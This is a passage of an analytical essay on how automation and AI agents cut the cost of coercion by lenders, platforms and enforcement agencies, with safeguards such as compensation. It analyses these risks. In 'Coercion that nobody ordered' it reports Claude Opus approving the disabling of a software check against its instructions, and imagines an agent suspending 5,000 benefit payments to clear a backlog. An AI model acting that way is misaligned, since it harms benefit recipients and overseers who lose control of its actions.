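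An agent that refuses illegal orders works best against a leader who breaks clear law, as Kapp did. Robodebt would have been harder to stop, because officials kept the legal doubts to themselves, and an agent that relied on their account of the law would have kept averaging incomes. In China, an agent that followed local law would help to detain dissidents. A government that controls the legislature can also make an order legal before giving it.

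### Who decides what a model refuses

This question led to an open dispute in February 2026. The US defence department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not drop terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label Anthropic a military supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department, which it said contained similar protections.

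The department argued that elected leaders and the law, not a private contractor, should decide how the armed forces operate. This is a serious argument, because few people would want an arms manufacturer to choose a country's wars, and a company that can forbid surveillance could later forbid something more defensible.

Anthropic replied that the law had not kept up with the technology. The government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing from commercial brokers, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. Justice Alito's point about GPS tracking applies here too, since a rule that permits every lawful use also permits surveillance that used to be too expensive to carry out.

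The restrictions at issue were contract terms, which are a different safeguard from a model's own refusal. A government can read the terms, argue about them in public and choose another supplier. It can't easily tell in advance what a model will refuse, and neither can the company that trained it. A legislature could remove some of this uncertainty by deciding which orders no AI agent in public service may carry out. Such a law would bind every supplier, so a department could not get around it by changing contractors, and the power to repeal it would lie with legislators, whom voters can remove.

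## Automatic sanctions by firms

Firms can coerce people without police or prisons by taking away something they depend on, such as a job, an account, a car or a line of credit. If software controls that thing, the firm can take it away with a single command, and no employee has to face the person who loses it. By contrast, a firm normally needs a court order to seize wages or evict a tenant.

A firm's cost of acting, c, also includes the profit it loses if a good customer or worker leaves, which a welfare office never has to consider. This is a reason to be careful, but a weak one when the person is easy to replace or has nowhere else to go.

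### Locking solar lamps in Uganda

A lender can usually repossess goods when the borrower stops paying, but someone has to find, collect and sell them. With remote lockout, the lender sends a signal that stops the goods from working until the borrower pays again. Lenders use it on phones in Mexico and India, on cars in the United States and on home solar systems in East Africa.

Gertler, Green and Wolfram (2021), in *Digital Collateral*, tested lockout with Fenix International, then the largest seller of home solar systems in Uganda. Fenix's most popular system powered a few lamps and a radio and charged phones. In May 2019 the researchers texted 27,081 customers who had finished paying for their systems, and 3,300 said they were interested in a loan for school fees. The loan was $81, about 6% of average yearly household income. Borrowers paid a $13 deposit and then less than a dollar a day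 for 100 days.

Customers were randomly assigned to three groups. Some were offered a loan that let Fenix lock their solar system whenever they fell behind on payments, others were offered the same loan without lockout, and a control group received no offer.

| | With lockout | Without lockout |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who took the loan | 44% | 51% |
| Average share of the loan repaid | 73% | 62% |
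| Borrowers who repaid in full within 200 days | 66% | 47% |

Lockout might raise repayment by discouraging people who expect to default from borrowing, or by pushing borrowers to pay when they would rather not. To separate the two effects, the researchers let another group accept a loan with lockout and then told them that Fenix would not use it. Comparing this group with the others suggests that about two-thirds of the increase in repayment came from the threat of lockout. The remaining third seems to have come from who took the loan, though that part could be due to chance.

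The lock replaced very little physical repossession. Fenix had the right to collect a system after 180 days without payment, but it did so in fewer than 5% of defaults, because many customers lived in places that were hard to reach and it had little use for the old parts. Most of the lockouts therefore added to Fenix's use of coercion.

Yet the borrowers seem to have gained from the loans. In a household with three school-age children, being offered any of the loans raised enrolment from 88% to 91% and spending on each child's schooling by 26%. Gertler and colleagues found no significant sign that the loans made families sell belongings or left them less able to cope with illness or unemployment.

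These benefits came from the loan itself, and families offered it without lockout gained about as much. The argument for lockout is that no lender would offer the loan otherwise. In the published version of the study (Gertler, Green and Wolfram 2024), lockout raised the lender's yearly return by 49 percentage points. Even with lockout, the loans in the experiment lost money, because Fenix lent larger sums than usual and accepted riskier customers. Its ordinary school-fee loans, which also used lockout, had been profitable.

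In return, families went without power. Fenix locked the median borrower's system for 50 of the first 200 days. Some people may have chosen not to pay on days when they needed little electricity, but others presumably had no money. The loans were also expensive, with a median yearly interest rate of 92%, though this was similar to that of other small loans in Uganda.

People who valued their electricity most were the most reluctant to accept lockout, which suggests that they understood the terms. But everyone in the experiment had already paid off one loan, so the results may not hold for people who struggle to repay from the start. The researchers also warn that some people borrow more than is good for them because they give too little weight to the future. Still, the experiment is good evidence that people can benefit from a system that makes it cheaper to punish them.

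### When a lock is too strong

The most effective lock is not always the best one. In a simplified version of the model that Gertler and colleagues use, the solar system is worth u to a household, the payment due is p, and a lock takes away a share λ of the system's value. A household that has the money pays if

λu ≥ p

If a household values the system at u = $10 and the payment p is $6, a lock that removes 60% of the value is enough to make the household pay. A household that has lost its income can't pay under any lock. It loses $6 under this lock and $10 under a complete one, and the lender gains nothing from the extra $4. Households that value the system less would pay only under a stronger lock, so the best strength depends on how many households can't pay and how many can but would rather not.

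Lockout also wastes more than a fine does, because it takes electricity from a family without giving it to anyone else.

Ford has applied for a patent on a weaker kind of lock, which could switch off the air conditioning, stereo or cruise control when a borrower falls behind on payments but leave the car drivable.

### Disabling cars

Many American lenders disable the whole car. By 2014 about two million vehicles had a device that lets a lender stop the engine from starting, according to KCUR's *Your Car Won't Start. Did You Make The Loan Payment?* (2014). The lenders mostly serve subprime borrowers, who have poor credit records, and some require the device for a loan.

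Hudson, a lawyer who writes compliance manuals, defends the devices as a milder substitute for repossession, which costs the borrower money and damages their credit record. The devices can also make repossession easier. CBS News describes how a lender can disable a car and then use its GPS tracker to find and collect it.

USASF, which managed car loans for a chain of dealers in the southeastern United States, suggests how much sooner a lender may penalize borrowers when the sanction is cheap. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. USASF Servicing, LLC* (2023), a complaint by the US consumer finance regulator, describes the company's policy. For the first four days after a missed payment, the car beeped for ten seconds whenever the driver turned it on or off. USASF disabled the car on the fifth day, but generally repossessed it only after 60 days.

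Someone who paid $100 a week would therefore have owed $100 when the car stopped working and about $900 when USASF sent someone to collect it. Part of this gap exists because repossession is more severe, and a lender would probably use the milder penalty first even if both cost the same. But no lender would send a tow truck over a payment that was five days late, so most of the early lockouts can't have replaced repossessions.

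USASF also made far more mistakes with lockouts, the cheaper sanction, than with repossessions. It admitted disabling at least 7,500 cars and sending more than 71,000 warnings by mistake, compared with 78 wrongful repossessions. At least 5,200 of the disabled cars belonged to people who were not in default or had promised to pay. The company blamed programming errors, faulty communication between systems and human error. The complaint does not give the total number of lockouts or repossessions, so the error rates could be similar. A wrongful repossession was worse for the driver, since USASF sold some of the cars and kept others for up to 17 days.

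CFPB's *USASF Servicing, LLC* reports that the company filed for bankruptcy and never answered the complaint. In November 2024 a court ordered it to pay a $10 million penalty and $32.6 million to customers for these and other practices, such as double billing.

Evidence that the devices help borrowers is much weaker than the evidence from Uganda. PassTime, which makes the devices, says they cut late payments from 29% to 7% (Van Allen, 2014, *Car Lenders Turn to Remote Disabling Devices for Missed Payments*). In a trade survey quoted in *Starter Cut-off Devices Keep Car Payments Coming But Scare Consumers*, 91% of dealers said the devices reduced their collection expenses. Neither figure comes from a comparison with similar borrowers who had no device, and neither shows whether lenders passed on any savings to borrowers.

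Unlike a lamp, a car is also how many people get to work, so disabling it can take away the income the borrower would have used to repay the loan. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Late payment?* (2018), some states require lenders to disclose the device, and some require a code that restarts the car in an emergency.

### Suing in bulk

A creditor who wants part of someone's wages has to sue. Court fees and the work of proving a debt should discourage small claims, but many defendants never respond, and the court then usually enters a default judgment, ruling for the creditor without testing the evidence. *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (2020) estimates that the number of debt suits in American state courts rose from under 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013. In places with data, more than 70% ended in default judgments.

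Automation helped some law firms to sue on a large scale. In 2014 the consumer finance regulator took action against Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, a Georgia firm that relied on software and non-lawyer staff to prepare its suits. The firm had filed more than 350,000 suits in Georgia between 2009 and 2013. One of its lawyers signed over 130,000 in two years. Even a lawyer who did nothing else for 2,000 hours a year would have had less than two minutes for each.

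The national increase can't be attributed to software alone, because Americans also borrowed more over those 20 years and more companies bought old debts cheaply to collect them. Both changes would have raised M, the number of possible cases, even if each suit had cost as much as before.

Lenders have since begun to use AI to phone people who are behind on their payments. *How Good Is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that AI was substantially less effective than human callers. Borrowers whom the AI had called first were still slightly behind in repayment a year later, even though people had taken over the calls within days. Lenders may still use AI, because if a call costs almost nothing, they can chase debts that would never have justified a human caller's time. The threshold for pursuing a debt would then fall, even though each call achieves less.

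### Deactivating drivers

Uber can stop drivers from working for it by deactivating their accounts. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber told a court that software first checked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team then made the decision. Drivers could also lose their accounts because of low customer ratings.

European data protection law generally forbids firms from using software alone to make decisions that seriously affect people. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of four drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud and permanently removed from its platform. Uber said that staff in Kraków had investigated each case. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court was not persuaded that this review was much more than symbolic. Nobody from Uber had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. The court therefore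 treated the decisions as fully automated.

Such a review adds almost nothing to c, so it barely raises the threshold. The court also ruled that Uber could not cite trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain the decisions. Uber did not comply, and in October the court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

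Drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company, brought a related case to the same court. They wanted to see the data behind their "fraud probability scores" and "earning profiles", and to know how Ola assigned rides. Lomas (2023), in *The Netherlands*, reports that the court ruled largely for the drivers in both the Uber and Ola cases.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine, €825 million, on Uber over deactivations between 2018 and 2022. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the authority found that Uber had temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings, without any human involvement. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers.

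Uber is appealing. It says it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, according to Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. But drivers earn nothing from Uber while suspended. As with HMRC's child benefit checks, people lost income before they could try to clear up the mistake.

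The scale of the problem is hard to judge. Uber says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, but that figure excludes drivers deactivated for suspected fraud. A British drivers' union has seen more than 1,000 cases since 2018 in which drivers said a company had wrongly dismissed them for fraud, according to Ropes & Gray's *Uber challenged over alleged use of automated decision making*. Those are allegations, and the Dutch authority has published no count of affected drivers. Without the number of suspensions and the share Uber later reversed, nobody can tell whether its software suspended drivers on weaker evidence than a human manager would have.

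The fine does not depend much on that number. The authority based it on Uber's worldwide turnover, and it came to about 1.85% of turnover for 2025, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). A large company can therefore expect a heavy penalty even if each suspension harms only one driver. The authority says Uber has since stopped the practice.

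### A rule that a person must decide

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further than data protection law by requiring a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a platform worker's account. Workers also have the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review important decisions, and to contest those decisions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

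Only four of the 27 EU countries wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had passed their laws by 1 December, and Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, lists Lithuania with them.

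About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). In the other 23 countries, most of these workers can't yet use the directive against a private company. They still have the data protection rules that the Amsterdam drivers relied on, but the European Commission proposed loosening those rules in November 2025. Under its proposal, a firm could in some circumstances leave a decision entirely to software even where a person could have made it.

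### Leaving and appealing

Customers and workers can sometimes escape a firm's sanctions by leaving, which people who owe a government money can't do. A driver whom Uber deactivates may be able to work for a competitor. The risk of losing people also gives firms a reason to avoid mistakes. Fenix, for example, hoped to sell further loans to people who repaid. But a borrower with a car loan can't switch lenders on the morning the car won't start, and subprime borrowers have few lenders to choose from.

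Social media companies impose sanctions on a scale that few governments could match. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) analysed 353 million moderation decisions that the eight largest platforms in the EU reported to a public database in its first 100 days, about 3.5 million a day. Many were mild, such as hiding a single post. But for someone who earns a living on a platform, losing an account can be as serious as losing a job, and moving to another platform means leaving the audience behind.

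People who can't leave need a way to challenge the decision, but firms usually have weaker obligations to provide one than governments do. The students in the United States whose immigration records officials terminated could argue in court that the government had broken its own rules and denied them a fair process. The US constitutional right to due process binds the government but not private companies, so a borrower has to rely on the loan contract and consumer law. Uber's contract allowed it to deactivate drivers, but the Amsterdam drivers won by invoking their rights over their personal data.

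Compensation can also be less certain when a firm imposes the sanction. Australia's government refunded hundreds of millions of dollars to people affected by Robodebt, because a court could hold it to account and it had the money. USASF had already filed for bankruptcy when the court ordered it to compensate its customers.

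## AI agents in enforcement agencies

A lender's software can lock a car because it only has to check whether a payment arrived. Many rules that government agencies enforce require more judgment. A tax inspector may have to decide whether a trader bought a laptop for work, and a welfare officer whether two people live together as a couple. Older software was little help with such questions, so agencies needed staff to answer them, and staff time limited how many cases they could handle. AI agents can now read the documents, ask for missing ones and reach a conclusion.

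### The stages of a case

| Stage | Older automation | What AI agents can add |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Cameras, matched records, risk scores | Reading accounts, contracts and messages for signs of a breach |
| Investigate | Form letters asking for documents | Choosing which records to request, comparing them and asking follow-up questions |
| Judge | Fixed tests, such as a speed limit | Weighing conflicting evidence and excuses |
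| Notify | Standard notices | Explaining the evidence in the particular case |
| Negotiate | Standard payment plans | Bargaining over the amount and the terms |
| Answer the appeal | Sorting and tracking files | Summarising the file and replying to each argument |
| Collect | Withheld refunds, benefit deductions, remote locks | Contacting the debtor and adjusting the demand to the reply |

Older automation mostly found cases, sent notices and collected money. Robodebt left the investigation to the recipient and used averaged income in place of judgement.

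Suppose a tax office suspects that a trader underpaid by $150 by claiming a private expense. Investigating would take an officer six hours at $60 an hour, or $360, so the office lets it go. An AI agent might read the receipts and exchange messages with the trader for $5, after which an officer would spend ten minutes checking the result, for $10. The smallest underpayment that covers the cost of pursuing it would fall from $360 to $15. A camera lowers the cost of enforcing one rule, but an agent could lower the cost of enforcing almost any rule that someone can explain in words.

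*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) notes that government work may suit AI agents well because agencies usually write down their rules and procedures. It adds that some countries already let AI handle routine cases by itself, but that no government has yet used agents across a whole service.

### A tax agency without enough auditors

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) lost about a quarter of its staff in 2025. According to FedScoop, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that an "AI boom" would make up for part of the loss.

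GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, counted 126 uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, 77 of them still in development. Of the 43 aimed at tax compliance and fraud, 18 were in operation. Most of the 43 give a case a risk score or recommend an audit, and an official decides whether to go ahead. The true total was higher because the IRS had left several tools for building criminal cases off its list. Cohn's *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the agency had hundreds of uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

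AI is also used in investigations. PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk* reports that IRS auditors use it to draft audit reports and document requests, which they review and finish. Criminal investigators use it to work through reports of suspicious transactions.

The IRS gave its first AI agents to the offices that deal with disputes and complaints. Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* (2025) describes a rollout in the Office of Appeals, the Office of Chief Counsel and the Taxpayer Advocate Service, which helps people who have problems with the IRS. The agents search files and summarise cases. An executive at Salesforce, which supplies them, said the agents are not allowed to make final decisions or pay out money.

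So far, there is little sign that AI has replaced auditors. The IRS's audit and collection staff fell from 27,217 in September 2024 to 19,612 a year later, according to the Treasury inspector general's findings, reported in Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says*. The IRS opened 30% fewer audits of individuals. Its division for small businesses and self-employed people stopped opening new ones between March and September 2025 because it did not know what resources it would have (The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026)). Audit revenue fell from $10 billion to $6.5 billion, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*.

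Collection revenue, by contrast, rose by 17% between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2025, largely because the IRS resumed automatic notices that it had paused during the pandemic. Sending notices takes few staff, unlike auditing. One official told GAO that the agency might never deploy a model for choosing which returns to audit, since it might have nobody to do the audits. Making cases easier to find does little to lower the threshold for coercion while investigating them still takes a lot of staff time.

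These figures are a poor test of agents, because the fiscal year ended in September 2025, before the agents arrived in November. Treasury officials told Reuters that enforcement revenue rose by 12% in the first five months of fiscal 2026, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. If revenue arrives evenly through the year, that is about $4.7 billion more than in the same months a year earlier. But the IRS collected about $2 billion from five cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS CEO Promises Audits of Wealthy as Democrats Slam Worker Cuts* (2026), so a few large taxpayers could explain a good part of the increase.

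In October 2026 the head of the IRS was promoting an "AI-first IRS". The agency had also hired more than 4,000 people that year, which left its headcount mostly unchanged (Heckman 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*).

### Plans and working systems elsewhere

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks and markets, is at an earlier stage. In a June 2026 speech, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, its chief executive said the FCA was "exploring" AI agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, which produce a billion rows of data a day. The agents would work alongside supervisors' judgement.

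The FCA has a strong reason to go further. It oversees about 35,500 firms and is preparing to check about 60,000 more for money laundering controls, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026). About two dozen professional bodies now share that work. Some of the FCA's future penalties will therefore replace ones those bodies would have imposed, and only the rest will count as expansion.

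Kansas already uses machines to decide some unemployment claims. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) reports that the state's new system handles "auto-adjudication" while workers focus on cases that need human judgement. The state rebuilt its old system after the pandemic, during which calls rose from 15,000 to 1.5 million a day. It is unclear whether the new system can refuse a claim without a person's approval. This matters because a refusal, unlike an approval, coerces people by taking away their income, as Michigan's false fraud findings did.

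In 2025, immigration officials needed only spreadsheets and a small team to search 1.3 million American student records. They skipped the expensive next step of finding out how each criminal charge had ended. An AI agent could do that work for a few dollars per student or less. It might have cleared many of the students whose charges a court had dismissed. It could also prepare a deportation case against each of the others, cheaply enough that cost would no longer limit how many the government pursued.

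### "We just don't have the resources anymore"

Agencies usually describe their AI as a helper whose work a person checks. But in October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" in government. "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

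Rojas's conditions were that agents should have "minimal privileges, minimal role", and should run without a person only where the agency has a good framework for managing risk, has analysed its networks and keeps a buffer zone between its internal systems and the outside world. The agency should also monitor its networks and tools continuously.

These conditions come from Rojas, a security manager who does not run an enforcement programme. They limit what an agent can reach but don't check whether its findings are right. An agent permitted only to suspend benefits could wrongly suspend thousands of them without exceeding its permissions, and network monitoring would show normal activity. An enforcement agency that borrowed the argument about resources would need other conditions, such as regularly checking a random sample of decisions against the original evidence.

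At the same conference, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, argued instead for keeping humans in the loop. Phogat compared careless use of AI to giving a gun to a child, since the adult stays responsible for what happens. Phogat was talking mainly about security threats, not decisions on who may enter the country.

Whether an agency short of staff has time for human review depends on how many cases its AI agent generates. If investigating a case by hand took six hours and checking the AI agent's work takes ten minutes, the agency can easily review the same number of cases as before. But if the AI agent multiplies the number of cases by 50, the agency needs more than eight hours of review for every six hours it used to spend investigating. It will then have too few staff to review every case, even though each case takes much less of their time.

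### Laws written for partial enforcement

Legislators usually set penalties knowing that the authorities will catch only some offenders. Suppose a city fines landlords $200 for each advertisement that leaves out a required detail, and its inspectors notice 2% of these advertisements. A landlord who posts 20 of them a year pays $80 on average. An AI agent that reads every advertisement would raise this to $4,000 without any change in the law. To keep the average at $80, the city would have to cut the fine to $4.

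Full enforcement changes the effect of rules about repeat offenders even more. Suppose the city suspends the licence of any landlord with two fines in a year. At the old rate of detection, about 6% of landlords with this habit would reach two fines, assuming inspectors notice each advertisement independently. With full enforcement, all of them would, so a rule meant for a few stubborn offenders would apply to every landlord who misread the form.

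Most landlords would correct their advertisements after the first fine, and if the missing detail protects tenants, the city gains a lot. The case against perfect enforcement is stronger when strict obedience to a rule does little good. Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026), in *Inside Baseball*, summarise three objections that legal scholars debated in the 2000s and after: breaking a rule can be a useful form of protest, emergencies call for human judgement, and much of social and economic life depends on some routine rule-breaking. One article considered a device that stops a car from starting when it detects alcohol on the driver's breath. Such a device makes no exception for someone driving an injured person to hospital.

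Unlike a breath sensor, an AI agent can ask what happened and apply an exception, which weakens the objection that automated enforcement can't allow for emergencies. The concern then becomes how the agency has told the agent to treat excuses, since the same instruction would apply to every case.

Even clear rules need interpretation. Wang and colleagues studied Major League Baseball's seven-year effort to automate the judgement of whether a pitch passes through the strike zone, an invisible box above home plate that the rulebook defines exactly. Human umpires had never enforced exactly the rulebook's zone, and the zone the league chose for its cameras in 2025 also differed from it. Fans still praised the machine for getting calls "correct". Wang and colleagues conclude that an enforcement system is better understood as the rule itself than as an approximation of it.

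The league also tried letting the machine make every call. In a 2024 survey, only 8% of players and coaches and 23% of fans preferred this. The most popular option, chosen by 54% of players and coaches and 47% of fans, was to let human umpires make the calls and allow teams to appeal to the machine. Losing a call in baseball is very different from losing a benefit, but the result suggests that people can trust a machine's accuracy and still not want it to enforce everything.

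Defenders of full enforcement can reasonably reply that a legislature can lower the penalty or allow a margin of error. New York did both with its speed cameras. But AI agents could enforce thousands of rules rather than one, and an agency could start using them long before legislators had reviewed the penalties. The agency can also set its own margin of error in the instructions it gives the software. That is quicker than waiting for legislators, but officials then decide what the law means in practice, perhaps without telling anyone.

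The other reply is that agents could make enforcement fairer. Matching records works best on income that someone else reports, such as wages, while an auditor has to examine complicated business income. In fiscal 2025, IRS audits of people with incomes above $400,000 fell by 27%, while automatic notices kept going out. Automated matching already enforces the law more fully against people with simple finances. Agents could reduce this gap by lowering the cost of complicated audits, and the IRS has aimed its AI for choosing cases at large companies, complex partnerships and wealthy individuals. Wealthy people might also lobby to change a bad rule once it applied to them in practice.

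### When contesting a decision becomes cheap

People who receive a notice can also use AI to understand the rule, check whether the agency applied it properly, write an objection and keep track of deadlines. Schmitz and colleagues looked for cases where this has already strained public services, considering 2,288 services across 13 areas of government in 12 countries. To count, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that requests had changed, and an official or reputable source who blamed AI. Only 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions met all three criteria.

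In 87% of the cases, people used AI to produce legal-sounding text with little effort, then submitted it by hand. Requests had become longer or more complex in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blamed AI for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. Some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. Dutch local authorities have seen a surge in objections to the property valuations they use for tax.

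Schmitz and colleagues make clear that their study can't show that AI caused these surges. Some began before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and officials could be wrong about whether AI wrote a letter. But government officials blamed AI in 69% of cases, and it would be odd for so many in different countries to make the same mistake. Many of the cases, such as comments on planning proposals, don't involve coercion. In the American cases, some people used AI to challenge other voters' right to be on the electoral roll, which is closer to helping the state coerce than to resisting it.

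For an agency that sends out penalties, appeals are part of the cost of acting. Suppose each notice costs $20 and each contest takes $400 of staff time. If a share q of people contest, the average cost per notice is

c = 20 + 400q

If people contest 5% of notices, each notice costs the agency an average of $40. If they contest 50%, the average rises to $220, and the agency should drop every case worth less than that. Limited staff may force it to drop cases sooner. An agency with enough people to handle 5,000 contests a year can send 100,000 notices at the 5% rate but only 10,000 at the 50% rate.

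Easy appeals could therefore restore much of the threshold that easier enforcement removed. They would also protect people like those Robodebt hurt most, who had a good answer but could not face the work of proving it. But guilty people can appeal too. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that the extra German claims were more likely to succeed than earlier ones, and large numbers of weak appeals delay the strong ones.

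Governments have already responded by making submission harder in 17% of the cases, and Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. Schmitz and colleagues think it plausible that such barriers will again become the default response to a sudden surge, because officials can introduce them quickly. A fee would lower q again, but the poorest people would often be the first to give up.

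### When an agent answers the appeal

In 25% of the cases, governments brought in AI tools of their own. Most of these tools handle a single step, such as spotting fake medical certificates. The table shows how the cost of a $20 notice would change if agents handled more of the work of answering appeals. It assumes that an agent working alone costs $10 per appeal and that one assisting an official halves the official's time.

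| Share contested | Staff answer | Agent assists staff | Agent answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $40 | $30 | $20.50 |
| 50% | $220 | $120 | $25 |
| 100% | $420 | $220 | $30 |

When AI agents answer appeals without staff, the number of appeals hardly matters to the agency. Even if everyone appealed, a notice would cost the agency less than it did when staff answered the few people who appealed.

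The agency still loses the penalty when an appeal succeeds. If half of all recipients appeal and 40% of them win, the agency keeps 80% of its penalties. To break even, it then needs a penalty of $275 if staff answer the appeals and about $31 if agents do. It could lower the $31 threshold by instructing its agents to concede less often.

An agent that assessed the evidence fairly could cancel an innocent person's notice within minutes, whereas Robodebt's victims waited months for anyone to read their payslips. An agent told to defend the agency's position could answer every argument fluently and never withdraw the notice. Both would look efficient in the agency's accounts. A right to reach a person would restore some of the cost. If one contest in ten went on to a $400 hearing, the average notice at the 50% rate would cost $45.

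The IRS is among the more cautious agencies in this table, since its AI agents help staff with appeals but don't decide them. Still, one of its lawyers, Rob Fitzpatrick, told Axios that it would be "negligence" not to use AI tools against big law firms. That is a fair point when the opponent is a corporation with hundreds of lawyers, but someone using a free chatbot to dispute a $300 bill would face the same tools.

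### Coercion that nobody ordered

So far, the agents have done what the agency wanted. They might also go further than anyone intended, as Claude Opus did in a small way in 2026 when, against its instructions, it approved switching off a faulty software check.

That happened in a test and hurt nobody, but an agent in an enforcement agency could do something similar. For example, an official might tell an agent to clear a backlog of 5,000 unanswered letters to benefit recipients. The agent has access to the payment system so that it can look up addresses. It notices that people reply within days when their payments stop, so it suspends all 5,000 recipients' payments, and the backlog disappears. Nobody ordered the suspensions or weighed their benefits against their drawbacks, so the threshold for using coercion had no effect.

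Fixed software can also impose penalties that nobody intended, as Queensland's camera system did when it doubled drivers' demerit points. That fault was the same in every case, so finding it once was enough to identify everyone affected. An agent can choose a different shortcut each time, so reviewing one case may reveal little about the others.

Blame is also harder to assign. Kolt imagines a founder who uses AI agents to research a market and build a product without supervision. One agent copies data from websites and may break their terms of use, and another may borrow patented designs. The law does not treat the agents as persons, and it may be hard to hold the founder responsible for actions they never ordered. An official whose agent suspended benefits could likewise say that they never ordered the suspension. If courts and voters accepted that excuse, agencies would expect less blame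 for an agent's overreach than for a deliberate order, and they would have less reason to supervise the agent closely.

Rojas's "minimal privileges" would help here more than anywhere else. An agent that can look up an address but can't stop a payment can't suspend anyone, however it interprets its instructions. The limits on the IRS's agents work the same way, but only if the software blocks the forbidden steps and the agent isn't merely instructed to avoid them.

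## Safeguards that raise the cost of coercion

Blocking an AI agent's access to the payment system stops it from suspending benefits on its own, but doesn't restrain officials who want benefits suspended. Legislators and courts can restrain those officials by restoring some of the effort and expense that machines remove.

| Safeguard | What it restores | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for wrongful acts | Money | Victims don't claim, or someone else pays |
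| Proof by the institution before it acts | The work of proving a case | AI makes that work cheap |
| A named official who signs | Reluctance | The official signs thousands of cases |
| Published counts and error rates | Expected blame | Voters don't care about the people affected |
| Caps and expiry dates | A limit on volume | Legislators renew without evidence |

None of these safeguards restores the danger to an institution's own people, since hardly anyone would put soldiers or police at risk just to make force rarer. So when institutions use drones or police robots, the other deterrents have to do more to limit force.

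### Paying for mistakes

At a cost of $100 per case, the invented agency sends 90,000 notices, and 25% of them are wrong. Suppose it has to pay $1,200 in compensation for each wrongful notice. The expected cost of a notice then rises by 0.25 × $1,200 = $300. The threshold rises from $100 to $400, and the agency sends 60,000 notices.

In general, if w is the share of notices that are wrong, s the share of victims who receive compensation and K the payment, the threshold is

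c = 100 + wsK

| | Threshold | Notices | Wrongful notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compensation | $100 | 90,000 | 22,500 |
| Every victim receives $1,200 | $400 | 60,000 | 15,000 |
| One victim in ten receives $1,200 | $130 | 87,000 | 21,750 |
| Every victim receives $1,200, and the agency checks cases first | $210 | 79,000 | 3,950 |

These figures assume the same error rate for all cases. If the agency is wrong more often in low-value cases, compensation will discourage those cases most.

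The last row assumes that a $50 check cuts the error rate from 25% to 5%. The check only adds to the agency's costs unless the agency has to pay compensation, in which case each check saves $240 in expected payments and is worth paying for. The agency then sends more notices than it would without checking, but far fewer of them are wrong.

Compensation does little if victims don't appeal. New York's vehicle owners rarely contest camera tickets, and most people in Robodebt's pilots never contacted the department. If one victim in ten receives compensation, the agency's threshold rises by only $30. A court could make up for this by multiplying the payment by ten, but nine victims in ten would still get nothing. An agency could instead audit a random sample of its decisions and, when it finds a fault that affects many people, pay all of them without waiting for claims.

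Compensation also fails as a safeguard if the people who make the decisions don't pay for it. Taxpayers are still paying for Robodebt more than a decade after officials designed it. Charging each year's compensation to the agency's own budget would bring the cost closer to the officials who decide. But the agency would then have a reason to deny its mistakes, so someone outside it should rule on the claims.

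### Proof, signatures and publicity

A law requiring an agency to prove its case before it acts would return e, the cost of establishing the facts, to the agency. Robodebt had shifted that cost to recipients. The near-certainty rule for American drone strikes worked similarly. Requiring proof first would also protect people who never open the agency's letter. But AI agents are reducing e. If an AI agent can collect someone's payslips for $5, requiring the agency to collect them will make debts more accurate but not much rarer.

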